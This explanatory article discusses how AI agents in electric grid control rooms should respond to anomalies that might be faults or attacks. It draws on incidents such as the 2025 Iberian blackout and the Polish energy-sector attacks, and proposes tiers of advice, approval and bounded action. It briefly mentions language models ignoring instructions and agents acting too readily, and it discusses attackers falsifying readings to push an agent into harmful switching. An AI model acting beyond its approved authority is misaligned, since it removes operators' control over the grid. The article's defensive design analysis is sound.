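# How autonomous grid-control agents should act when a fault might be an attack

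## Grid control, its automation and the place of AI agents

A grid-control agent is software that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) model to interpret data from an electric power grid and to recommend or carry out actions. Such an agent will eventually encounter an anomaly, which is a reading, alarm or equipment operation that does not fit the expected state of the grid. The cause could be a failed sensor, a broken communications link, a branch on a power line or an intruder in the control system. These causes can look alike on a screen in the first minutes, but the right response to one may be wrong for another. What an agent can sensibly do in those minutes depends on how people and older automation already run the grid.

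### Keeping supply and demand in balance

The *Reliability Primer* (2024) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator, gives two reasons why running a grid is difficult. The first is that power stations have to produce electricity at the instant customers use it, because it is hard to store cheaply in bulk, although batteries are changing this. The second is that nobody can direct alternating current the way valves direct water. The current spreads over every available path between generators and customers, and trouble in one place can spread very quickly to others.

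Grid frequency shows whether electricity supply matches demand. In North America, the current completes 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz). Frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less. The conventional generators in a connected region all turn in step, so the sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky, in FERC's example, can lower the frequency from Miami to Toronto. Large deviations can damage turbines. Extremely low frequency triggers load shedding, the automatic disconnection of blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

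In the United States, several kinds of organisation share the work of controlling the grid. A balancing authority matches generation to demand within its boundary, a transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in its area, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wide region and has the highest authority. Their operators staff control rooms around the clock. They monitor alarms and trends, choose which generators run, decide when equipment may come out of service for maintenance, and order breakers to be opened or closed.

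### From field device to control room

Operators see the grid almost entirely through remote measurements. Instruments in a substation measure currents and voltages and register whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. A remote terminal unit, a small computer on the site, gathers these values. The supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) then collects them from all the sites, typically every two to six seconds, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the continent's reliability standards. SCADA usually polls one point after another, so the values are taken at slightly different times, but NERC considers them good enough for balancing supply and demand.

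SCADA passes the values to the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that the North American Transmission Forum (NATF) calls the operators' primary tool. One program in the EMS, the state estimator, finds the grid state that best fits all the measurements and flags those that do not fit. Another program calculates what would happen if a given piece of equipment failed. Commands travel the other way, from the operator's screen through SCADA to the breaker.

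An agent that takes its data from the EMS is last in this chain, so a value that went wrong at the sensor, in the remote terminal unit or on the communications link can look like any other value when it arrives. Parts of the EMS also fail sometimes. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* cites 521 EMS events that companies reported between October 2013 and April 2019, close to eight a month. Reporting was voluntary, so the true number was probably higher.

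### Who acts in a second and who acts in an hour

The fastest layer is protection. A protective relay monitors a local quantity, such as current, oil level or temperature (PJM, 2025), and when it passes a preset limit, the relay trips a circuit breaker that disconnects the line. The relay often recloses the breaker after a short delay in case the fault was temporary. If the fault persists, the line stays disconnected until a crew has dealt with it. If the first relays fail, backup relays disconnect a larger section after a set time. The initial trip takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on the cause, so the relay responds the same way to lightning and to a saboteur if they produce the same surge of current.

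Governors, the speed controls on individual generators, act next. They begin to raise or lower the generators' power output within moments of a change in frequency, without instruction from a control room. They stop the frequency from falling further but do not bring it back to 60 Hz.

That job belongs to automatic generation control (AGC), a function of the EMS. AGC computes a number called area control error (ACE), which tells a balancing authority how far it is from meeting its obligations. Leaving out small correction terms, the formula is:

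ACE = (actual net interchange − scheduled net interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Net interchange is the power flowing out to neighbouring areas, so imports count as negative. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number in megawatts (MW) per 0.1 Hz that sets how much the area must help correct frequency deviations. In NERC's worked example, an area has agreed to import 300 MW but is importing 310, frequency is 60.01 Hz, and B is −50. ACE is then (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01 = −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the area should be generating 5 MW more. The full formula includes a term for meter error, but someone must first discover and estimate that error. Until then, a 10 MW meter error puts ACE off by 10 MW, and AGC will move generators to correct an imbalance that does not exist.

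| Layer | Time scale | What acts |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Fractions of a second | Local devices with preset limits |
| Inertia and governors | From the first instant to about a minute | Spinning machines and their speed controls |
| Automatic generation control | New calculation at least every 6 seconds; correction over 1 to 10 minutes | EMS software |
| Operators and dispatch | Minutes to hours | People, with the help of EMS studies |

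A language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow for a control loop that must finish in a tenth of a second. A small trained model inside a relay or local controller could keep up, but nobody could review its decision before it took effect. Dispatch is slow enough for conventional software to check an agent's proposal, and usually for a person to review it too.

Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, and seven partner agencies describes a similar arrangement for operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Lightweight predictive models may run in local controllers, for instance to detect anomalies. At the SCADA level, such models can look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators. One level higher, AI may offer recommendations. Language models typically belong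 in the business network, where they may work on data exported from OT. The agencies say these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

### The single-failure rule

Grid operators assume that equipment will fail without warning, so they run the system to stay within emergency ratings and stability limits after the loss of its most important single generator or transmission facility. This is called the N-1 criterion. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 500 MW in an emergency. If each is carrying 300 MW and one fails, the other has to carry all 600 MW, so it overloads and may trip too. Operators must therefore limit the combined flow to 500 MW even when both lines are working.

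A loss leaves the grid less able to withstand another failure. Operators must bring it back within normal limits as soon as practical and, according to FERC, within 30 minutes at most. They must also restore it to a condition in which it can survive the next-worst single loss.

Under this rule, the grid should survive the loss of any one line, whatever the cause, so an agent facing an unexplained anomaly rarely has to identify the cause to keep the power on. However, an agent that disconnects a healthy line on a false suspicion uses up the safety margin itself. The rule also gives less protection against a deliberate attack. FERC notes that operators run most areas to withstand two or more simultaneous losses, for example around a dense city, or where two lines share a structure that a single lightning strike could hit. Planners choose these combinations with accidents in mind, and an attacker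 could target different ones.

### Language models, learned controllers and narrow models

"AI agent" covers software of very different construction, and the differences matter most when the data are wrong.

A language-model assistant takes a request in plain words, breaks it into steps, calls other programs to carry them out, and writes up the result. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* is a research system of this kind in which several agents have separate tasks. One schedules generation, while another pulls in weather forecasts, simulates a hurricane, and checks where equipment could fail and how outages might spread. Language models coordinate the agents and explain the results to the operator. These models are known to hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, so *GridMind* takes every number from established analysis tools and verifies it before the user sees it.

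Argonne tested GridMind on standard power-grid models with several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and reports that it consistently gave correct results. This is encouraging about its arithmetic and reasoning, but it is not evidence of how GridMind handles anomalies, since Argonne describes no trial with false or missing readings. Given a false voltage, even a sound power-flow program will return a precise result that does not describe the real grid, and the language model will explain that result fluently.

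A reinforcement-learning controller learns by trial and error, adjusting its policy to collect more of a numerical reward that depends on the results of its actions. It trains in a simulator because it can't practise on a live grid. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory review of AI in power transmission and distribution, reports that researchers have studied such controllers for automatic generation control (AGC), battery dispatch and network switching. Poor training or adversarial inputs could cause a controller to break grid limits, and a good simulator needs a good model of the grid, which utilities often lack. The review describes one remedy, a hybrid in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based program checks it.

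Narrow models do one job, such as forecasting demand or flagging unusual data. Some learn from labelled examples of past events. Others learn only what normal operation looks like and flag whatever departs from it, so they can catch events that nobody has labelled. Stewart and colleagues illustrate the second approach with "a squirrel or a physical attack causing a fault". A detector of this type would flag both but could not, on that basis alone, distinguish between them. A narrow model becomes an agent in the full sense only when its output leads to a recommendation or an action.

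### What was running in 2025 and 2026

Deployment was most advanced for narrow models. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes tools in service at the Texas grid operator that forecast how much charge the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The tools include a short-term forecast that covers the next two hours in five-minute steps. ERCOT was still developing a detector for anomalous market prices. Its staff had found that most such anomalies came from erroneous input data, and that the existing rule-based check could miss some for more than six months. ERCOT listed reinforcement learning for grid control, and language models that advise operators in real time, only as possible future uses.

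The best-documented language-model deployment is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), and it deals mainly with paperwork rather than switching. Companies must ask CAISO before taking a line or a generator out of service, and CAISO must check how each request would affect reliability. In mid-2025 Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that operators were testing four agents one at a time. One extracted keywords from free-text notes, and others searched for similar past outages. The agents made recommendations to staff, who made the decisions.

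A year later the system was in daily production, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a panel at the 2026 general meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, a professional body for engineers. Each night the agents review more than 500 outage requests for the next day in under eight minutes. Staff had been spending about 40 combined hours reviewing each day's requests. Another agent monitors critical outages continuously and raises alerts. Khuhro is an executive of OATI, the company that built the system and convened the panel, so these are a vendor's figures, and they measure speed rather than how often the agents miss something. When the audience asked about missed events, the panel recommended benchmarking against classical methods and keeping people in the loop.

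Of the panel's three presentations, only CAISO's described a deployment, although Khuhro presents all three as deployments. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory described an architecture in which agents fetch grid data in a standard vocabulary and call conventional power-flow solvers. Its speaker warned that language models invent data categories and ignore instructions, and that stale data could lead to invalid answers and potentially cascading failures. The Electric Power Research Institute outlined a vision of a future control room that preserves manual control.

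Some local distribution networks already use software that acts without waiting for a person. Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana, where an AI system uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures and has reportedly prevented 536 outages, partly by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. Outages that did not happen are hard to count, and mistakes on a neighbourhood circuit do less harm than they would on a high-voltage corridor. The same review finds the industry cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation.

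Grid operators' own statements late in 2026 also indicate that agents with their own authority over a transmission grid were still something to prepare for. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." The tool PJM was already using reviews applications from new power plants. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven or unauditable outputs were holding back broader use. Even so, the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, the research programme to which GridMind belongs, funds tools that support control-room operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

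### Fault, attack and the two meanings of attribution

Power engineers often use "fault" to mean a short circuit, as when a tree or an animal touches a line and current takes a path it should not. In a wider sense, a fault is any non-malicious failure of equipment, software, a sensor or communications. This sense contrasts with an attack, which is a deliberate malicious act against the grid or its control systems. If a saboteur brings down a line, the resulting short circuit is a fault in the first sense but not the second.

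Sensor spoofing is an attack in which someone deliberately makes a sensor, or the system that reads it, report false values. The power equipment itself may be working normally throughout. A broken sensor can report the same false values, so knowing that a reading is wrong is not enough to tell why.

FERC's *Grid Reliability and the Role of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* lists equipment failures and cyberattacks together among the sudden disturbances a grid must withstand. That grouping is right for the first seconds, but afterwards the cause begins to matter. An intruder, unlike a burnt-out transformer, may deliberately strike again at a different substation, and may have altered the readings an operator would check.

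Security specialists usually use "attribution" to mean identifying who carried out an attack. An operator or agent must first decide whether there was an attack at all. Operators need an answer while they are still restoring the grid's margin, and a rough probability is enough. Identifying the attacker may take investigators months and require forensic evidence and intelligence that no control room holds. The attacker's identity would seldom change the immediate choices anyway, since the case for distrusting a substation's readings and sending a crew is much the same whether the intruder is a criminal gang or a foreign state. Investigators do, however, need the agent to keep a faithful record of its inputs and actions. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could currently reconstruct which data an AI system had used, what actions it took and why.

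## Incidents in which operators could not tell a fault from an attack

Operators can rarely wait to act until they know whether an anomaly is a fault or an attack. Official investigations of five incidents give an idea of how long finding out takes and what people do in the meantime. Three of the incidents began without malice: a substation fire in London and the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids, both in spring 2025, and the North American blackout of 2003. The other two were attacks on Polish energy sites in December 2025.

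### The substation fire that closed Heathrow

At 23:21 on 20 March 2025 a large transformer tripped at North Hyde, a substation in west London that supplies some 70,000 customers and part of Heathrow Airport. Alarms reached the control rooms of National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the transformer, and of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand across Great Britain. By then relays had already cut off the transformer, in about 110 milliseconds according to NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025). A standby transformer then switched in automatically, and no customers lost power. A minute later the London Fire Brigade received its first call about a fire.

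The screens showed two working transformers at the site again. But both now depended on a single circuit from the transmission grid, and at 23:49 that circuit also tripped. North Hyde lost its supply, and 71,655 customers lost power. At 01:11 Heathrow's managers decided to close the airport.

Sabotage could easily explain two transformer trips 28 minutes apart at a substation that feeds Europe's largest airport. Fires of this kind are also rare, and National Grid's last one on an in-service transformer of this class had been in 2013. The Metropolitan Police investigated with support from its Counter Terrorism Command and closed the investigation on 25 March, five days after the fire, having found no evidence of anything suspicious.

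The engineers on site could not have waited five days for the police to reach a conclusion, and their work did not depend on it. Whatever had caused the fire, firefighters could not enter safely until someone had isolated and earthed the equipment. That switching took from 01:35 to 05:36. The local distribution company then brought in power from a neighbouring substation and restored supply to every household by 12:24.

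The technical cause took longer to establish. *National Energy System Operator publishes interim findings from the review* (2025), released in May, still listed the root cause of the fire as an open question. The final report, dated 30 June, 102 days after the event, concluded that moisture had most likely entered a bushing, the insulated connector that carries current into the transformer's tank, and caused a short circuit. The resulting arc ignited the oil. In July 2018, staff had recorded a moisture reading from an oil sample that, under National Grid's own guidance, meant a fault was imminent and the bushing needed replacing, but nobody acted on it.

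The best evidence for a fault had been in a maintenance database for almost seven years, and none of it appeared among that night's alarms. An agent that could read only the live data could not have found it.

Some of what happened will probably never be known. Fire damage to a wiring cabinet generated so many event records that they overwrote the data from the second trip. Two explanations for that trip remain: damage to the cabinet, or a flashover on a bushing that flying porcelain had struck. NESO also doubts that anyone can become more certain about the first failure, because the fire destroyed so much of the transformer. An agent instructed to wait until it had established the cause might never act.

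### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Five weeks later, continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire grid. The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

The operators had hours of warning that something was odd, but very little indication of what it was. The fullest public account of their morning comes from a Spanish government committee, which approved its report on 16 June 2025. Voltages had been fluctuating unusually since about 9:00, and the swings grew from 10:30. Power companies rang Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, to ask what was happening. Yet the readings stayed almost entirely within the permitted range.

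Similar trouble had occurred on 22 and 24 April, both times around the top of the hour, when schedules for cross-border trade change and large flows of power shift with them. On 24 April, voltages sagged between 18:00 and 18:03 as exports to France rose by 1,220 MW and solar output climbed by about 900 MW, which explained the sag without an attack. The collapse on 28 April came at 33 minutes past the hour, away from any schedule change, so a person or agent who had learnt the previous week's pattern could not have explained it the same way.

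At 12:03 the voltage and frequency began to oscillate about once every 1.7 seconds. This was faster than the oscillations common in the European grid, and instruments as far away as Germany registered it. At one 400 kV substation in Extremadura, in western Spain, the voltage swung by almost 33 kV from peak to trough.

Red Eléctrica called its French counterpart at 12:04. The two companies followed an existing protocol, cutting Spain's exports and switching a direct-current link between the countries to a fixed flow. Red Eléctrica also reconnected five high-voltage lines, because a more tightly meshed grid damps oscillations better. The oscillation died away after less than five minutes. A slower and larger one began at 12:19 and lasted a little over three minutes. The operators responded by cutting exports further and reconnecting two more lines. They also looked for a conventional power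 station in the south that could help control the voltage, but the quickest needed an hour and a half to start.

These measures act on the oscillation itself, so operators could use them without knowing its cause. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) concludes that they damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, though it was still within limits. Lightly loaded lines push voltage up. During the oscillations, the operators had also disconnected several shunt reactors, coils that lower voltage, because the voltage was dipping too low. They reconnected five between 12:26 and 12:28. The switching is manual, and by 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected.

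Then the voltage began to rise steadily across the grid. At 12:32:57 a transformer's protection disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar generation in Granada. That generation had been absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage but does no useful work, so losing it raised the voltage further. Nineteen seconds later another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed within about a second by 928 MW across several provinces. Each disconnection raised the voltage and made the next more likely. Automatic load shedding started but could not help, because it corrects a shortage of generation and the problem was excess voltage. By 12:33:30, 33 seconds after the Granada disconnection, the grid had lost power.

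#### Ruling out an attack

Those last seconds were so sudden that an attack seemed plausible. On 29 April the Audiencia Nacional (2025), Spain's national criminal court, opened an inquiry into possible computer sabotage. The court noted in its order that 15 gigawatts of generation, 60% of what the country was consuming, had been lost in five seconds, which had never happened before. It considered the cause unknown and cyberterrorism a possibility.

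Red Eléctrica disagreed on the same day. *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout* (Clark and Weise, 2025) reported that the company's head of system operation services ruled out a cybersecurity incident at its control centre, but called the conclusion preliminary. This was a narrower statement than the headlines suggested, because the Granada disconnection happened in equipment belonging to a group of private generators, and the control centre's logs could not show whether anybody had tampered with that equipment.

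Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, kept the question open for this sort of reason. At a press conference on 29 April, he welcomed the company's statement but insisted on an independent analysis, without discarding any hypothesis, according to the official transcript, La Moncloa's *Comparecencia del Presidente del Gobierno tras las reuniones del Consejo de Seguridad* (2025). He had also spoken with Ukraine's president, who offered his country's experience in case this turned out to be a cyberattack. Sánchez also warned the public that there was no conclusive evidence of a terrorist attack.

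Operators restored supply without waiting for the investigations. Red Eléctrica had re-energised every transmission substation by 04:00 on 29 April and restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025), before news of the court's inquiry broke. Sánchez announced that the grid would run especially cautiously for the rest of that day, relying on conventional generators, an example of what operators call conservative operations. This precaution was reasonable whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

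The Spanish government used six rapid-response teams to rule out an attack. They examined Red Eléctrica first, then the control centres of other companies, then data from the power plants those centres run. They gathered about 133 gigabytes of data. They prioritised the 15 minutes before the collapse and worked back over the preceding seven days, looking for unauthorised access, malicious code and unexplained commands. They also compared their findings with known attacks on grids abroad. Much of the delay came from companies, which supplied information voluntarily, quickly at first and then more slowly. Owners who shared a connection to the grid sometimes argued over whether to cooperate.

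Seven weeks after the blackout, the committee concluded that it had found no indication of a cyberattack in the organisations it had examined ("en las entidades analizadas"). Some companies had no central store of activity logs, others did not collect all the logs the investigators would have liked, and some had too little separation between their office networks and their operational technology. The gaps in the logs make the committee's finding weaker evidence that there was no attack.

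The physical explanation makes up for much of this. ENTSO-E's panel, with 49 members from across Europe, traced the cascade to several interacting weaknesses. Renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose. Some conventional generators absorbed less than they should have, and many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid. These weaknesses could have caused the cascade without an attacker. But the physical explanation alone does not quite rule one out, because the committee linked the 12:03 oscillation to the operation of a single installation, and somebody could in principle have made that installation misbehave. The conclusion that the cascade was a fault is well supported only when the engineering analysis is combined with the search of the computer systems.

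The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the event. The court also eventually closed its case. El Cronista reported that the judge found not even a minimal indication of terrorist sabotage. Ara's *Causes of the power outage* says the dismissal is provisional, so the case can be reopened if new evidence turns up.

In hindsight, the "five seconds" that struck the court and the prime minister were the end of a process that had been building since mid-morning. A very fast collapse can look like the work of a single attacker to someone who hasn't seen what led up to it.

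### The afternoon the alarms stopped

By 13:13 on 14 August 2003, an operator at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, was already uneasy about low voltages. The operator asked for more reactive power to support them, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*. The dispatchers agreed that voltages were low but considered them in line with what they had seen before. Managers spoke of "peak load conditions on a less than peak load day".

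At about 14:14 FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed. According to a chronology by the news outlet BTW Media, which draws on the task force's final report, the grid remained within its operating limits for another 51 minutes, although it was weaker than its operators understood. At 15:05:41 a high-voltage line failed after contact with a tree. More lines failed over the next hour, the voltage sagged, and power shifted onto the remaining lines. *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003) reports that the loss of one of these, the Sammis-Star line, cut the high-voltage path into northern Ohio and set off the cascade that left 50 million people without power.

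When alarm software crashes, operators may see the same thing they would see if an intruder had disabled it. Worse, their screens may look as they do when nothing is wrong. FirstEnergy had not reached the point of choosing between fault and attack, because it "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system", according to the task force, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. An agent that relied on the same alarm system would also have had no warning. People might even have been reassured if they took the agent's lack of warnings as independent confirmation that nothing was wrong.

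According to the same newspaper report, FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its own system around Cleveland. To make that decision, its operators needed to know which lines were out and how heavily loaded the others were, but not why the alarm software had failed or whether a tree or a saboteur had taken out the first line.

The American and Canadian task force published its first findings after three months and, according to FERC's *Power Blackout*, its final report on 5 April 2004, nearly eight months after the blackout. The task force attributed the start of the blackout to deficient practices, equipment and human decisions, and put FirstEnergy's inadequate awareness of its own situation first among them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), which followed in July, goes further and does not count "the alarm processor failed" or "a tree contacted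 a power line" as causes. It identifies the causes as the decisions and omissions of the people and organisations responsible for such things.

The "cause" of a blackout can mean several things, which take different amounts of time to establish. A relay can register a short circuit at once, an inspector may find the tree responsible the same week, and explaining why nobody had trimmed it can take most of a year. That explanation matters for preventing the next blackout, but an operator choosing the next switching action needs at most the first two findings.

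### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during severe winter weather, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant in Poland. The plant supplies heat to almost half a million people. The coordinated attacks took place in the morning and afternoon, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency response team. Paganini (2026), in *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*, reports that the attackers disrupted communications but electricity generation and heat supply continued.

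The visible effect for a control room was therefore trouble communicating with plants that were still running, which is one of the most common problems in grid operation. During the Spanish restoration eight months earlier, several distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely even after the power had returned, and had to send crews to do it by hand. Control rooms and field crews also had trouble reaching each other. Investigators found no trace of an attacker in the Spanish blackout, but similar trouble was the main effect on operations of the attack in Poland.

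The operator of a single Polish wind farm would have seen one lost link. Someone had to compare reports from different sites to see how many had run into trouble on the same day. That number ought to have raised suspicion quickly, though a failure at a shared telecommunications supplier might produce a similar pattern.

CERT Polska published its report by the end of January 2026, about a month after the event. By then nobody seriously doubted that there had been an attack, but experts disagreed about who was behind it, which made no difference to the repairs the wind farms' owners had to make. CERT Polska pointed to a group with links to Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had named a different group with moderate confidence.

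In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also targeted a second combined heat and power plant the previous December. Its investigation took more than three months and uncovered a way in that nobody had observed before. CERT Polska described the incident as "considerably more complex than initially believed". The public account of the campaign was therefore incomplete for about eight months, even though everyone involved knew it was an attack and Poland's national team was investigating.

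### How long the answers took

| Incident | What operators saw | First official finding | Fullest official account | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Hyde fire, March 2025 | Transformer alarms, then a second trip after 28 minutes | 5 days (police: nothing suspicious) | 102 days | Fault: probably moisture in a bushing |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Restless voltage, oscillations, then collapse | 7 weeks (government report: no sign of a cyberattack) | Almost 11 months | Fault: cascade of disconnections caused by high voltage |
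| North American blackout, August 2003 | Low voltage, then alarms that had stopped working | 3 months | Nearly 8 months | Fault: poor awareness of the grid's state, failed software, lines touching trees |
| Polish wind, solar and heat plants, December 2025 | Disrupted communications; supply continued | About 1 month | About 1 month | Attack |
| Second Polish heat plant, December 2025 | Not public before August 2026 | About 8 months | About 8 months | Attack |

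The table gives the time to a published finding, and insiders will often have known earlier. Even with a generous allowance for that, relays and operators acted far sooner, based on what the grid was doing. The quickest official answer about malice in any of these cases took five days. The relays at North Hyde acted within 110 milliseconds, and Red Eléctrica was on the phone with its French counterpart about a minute after the oscillation began. FirstEnergy's operator was asking for voltage support almost two hours before the first line touched a tree.

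People also made mistakes, both by suspecting too much and by suspecting too little. In Spain, a court and the government seriously considered sabotage when the actual problem was voltage control. In Poland, the first public account understated how far an attack had reached, and in Ohio, dispatchers thought a weakening grid was normal.

These mistakes differ greatly in the harm they do. Spain's suspicion of an attack took up investigators' time but did not delay the restoration, because the people restoring the grid did not wait for the investigation. The suspicion would have done more harm if an operator, or an agent with the authority to switch equipment, had acted on it by disconnecting healthy plants. Failing to notice an attack can leave people trusting a compromised site for months. The Ohio case shows that an unnoticed weakness in the grid can do more damage than a wrong guess about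 whether a fault is an attack.

These incidents are well documented because they were exceptional, so the table's three faults and two attacks don't show what share of anomalies are attacks. The three faults shut an airport or blacked out whole regions. The Polish attacks interrupted no supply, but they drew official reports because they were attacks. A communications failure with the same effect and an innocent cause would have led only to a repair ticket. The EMS failures that companies report every month are more typical of everyday anomalies, and hardly any of them became well known.

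There is also a bias in the opposite direction, which is harder to correct, because an attack that everyone mistakes for a broken modem is never counted as an attack. People discuss attacks that cause blackouts, as in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, for years, while quieter ones may be logged as maintenance problems. Published case histories don't show how many attacks were missed this way, so estimates of the base rate, the share of anomalies that are attacks, have to come from another source.

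## Deciding in advance what the agent may do alone

When the Iberian grid began to oscillate, Red Eléctrica could act within minutes partly because it and its French counterpart already had a protocol for oscillations. Nobody had to work out at 12:04 who had the right to cut exports. A company that puts an agent in its control room similarly needs a written list of what the agent may do alone, what it may only propose, and what it may not do at all.

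It's best to list what an agent may do alone before an incident, because during one the people who could grant it more authority have the least time to think. Setting the limits in advance also keeps an attacker from expanding the agent's powers by falsifying its readings, which would be possible if the agent could do more whenever it judged that there was an emergency.

Human operators have needed advance authority too. FirstEnergy could have prevented the 2003 blackout by disconnecting the Cleveland area. The US-Canadian task force later recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they disconnect customers under approved guidelines, since people hesitate to take a drastic step if they expect to be blamed for it. An agent doesn't risk losing a job, so the greater worry is that it will act too readily. In both cases, someone has to decide beforehand, in calm conditions,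 which drastic steps are legitimate. CISA and ASD's ACSC also ask owners to assign roles and responsibilities clearly, so that it is clear who was responsible after a safety or operational incident.

### Advice, approval and bounded action

An agent with read-only access can look at grid data and advise operators, but it cannot send commands. Suppose a breaker's status reads "open" while the meters on the same line show 180 MW flowing through it (an illustrative figure). The agent points out the contradiction and suggests that the operator phone the substation. ERCOT argues more generally that real-time recommendations help operators decide faster in critical moments.

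Engineers can build the read-only limit into the network itself. CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the OT network pushes data out to the AI system and gives it no standing connection back in. The agent then cannot operate a breaker even if its model malfunctions or someone manipulates it. Its advice can still do harm. An operator who relies heavily on the agent may miss whatever the agent misses, and a wrong explanation stated confidently can send a crew to the wrong substation.

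When an action needs approval, the agent prepares it and a person decides whether it happens. Suppose the voltage at a 400 kV substation has climbed to 418 kV. The agent proposes connecting a shunt reactor and attaches a power-flow study that predicts a fall to 411 kV (these figures are illustrative). The operator reads the study and approves the action, and conventional software sends the command.

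An operator's approval should cover one action under stated conditions, and it should expire. Spain's operators had to reverse some of their reactor switching within minutes, so a proposal to disconnect a reactor could have been sensible at 12:20 and harmful at 12:30. If the operator had been on the phone in between and approved the proposal late, the agent would have carried out an action that no longer made sense.

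Research prototypes follow the same pattern. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, by Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues, describes agents that study the control systems of simulated small nuclear reactors. One agent inspects code and network activity without changing anything, and another drafts recovery plans. A supervising agent passes messages between them, and fixed rules screen inputs and outputs. No agent may modify the simulated plant without explicit authorisation. The system illustrates one way to divide permissions, but it has run only in simulation, so it offers no evidence that the division works in a live plant.

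Bounded action goes further: the agent acts without asking, inside limits that people have approved. For example, an agent might adjust a battery's output by up to 20 MW in either direction to help correct frequency, for at most 15 minutes at a time. The most energy it could add or withdraw in one go is 20 MW × 0.25 hours = 5 megawatt-hours. A conventional controller between the agent and the battery would reject any command outside those limits. (The figures are illustrative.)

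Limits that look small at one site can add up. If the same agent ran a hundred such batteries and acted on the same false frequency reading, it could move 2,000 MW at once, almost exactly what Spain lost in the three disconnections that began its grid collapse. An agent therefore needs a limit on its total effect across all sites as well as one for each device.

### Which actions belong where

A company can sort actions by whether someone can undo them, how far their effects reach, and how much time there is to decide. The table shows one reasonable way to sort them, based on judgement rather than an official scheme.

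| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Time usually available | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag a suspect value or request a second reading | Yes | No direct effect on the grid | Any | Agent alone |
| Adjust one battery within a small limit | Yes, in seconds | One site | Seconds to minutes | Agent alone, inside enforced limits |
| Connect a shunt reactor | Usually, in minutes | Voltage in one area | Minutes | Operator approves |
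| Open a healthy transmission line | Not reliably | Power flows across a region | Minutes or longer | Operator approves, after a study |
| Disconnect customers | Supply can return, but the harm may last | A district or more | Seconds if frequency is collapsing, otherwise minutes | Existing relays in seconds, operators otherwise |
| Change relay settings or clear event records | Records, no; settings, perhaps too late | Protection of the site, and any later investigation | Hours | Closed to the agent |

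Reversibility is hard to judge from the command alone, because it also depends on the state of the grid. An agent can open a breaker with one command and close it with another, but while the line is open, a second line may overload and trip. The remote link may also fail before the breaker is closed again, as happened at some Spanish substations during the restoration. Relying on a remote reversal is riskier during an unexplained anomaly, because the anomaly may itself be a communications problem.

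Time is easier to put into numbers. Waiting for approval is acceptable when

time to detect + time to analyse + time for a person to decide + time to switch < time until harm.

Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes before it must trip, and that detection takes 10 seconds, the agent's analysis 20 seconds, the operator's decision four minutes and the switching one minute. The total is five and a half minutes, so the agent has time to ask the operator. Spain's final cascade took 33 seconds, far less than the four minutes allowed here for the operator's decision.

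### What the authorities ask for

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations says the operator should have the final input on AI-generated actions. The paper is advice, not one of NERC's mandatory reliability standards. "Final input" could mean that a person confirms each action before it happens, or only that a person can always overrule the agent, which would allow some actions to go ahead unconfirmed. Confirming each action is practical for opening a transmission line, but not for a battery that changes its output every few seconds, because the operator would spend all their time approving changes.

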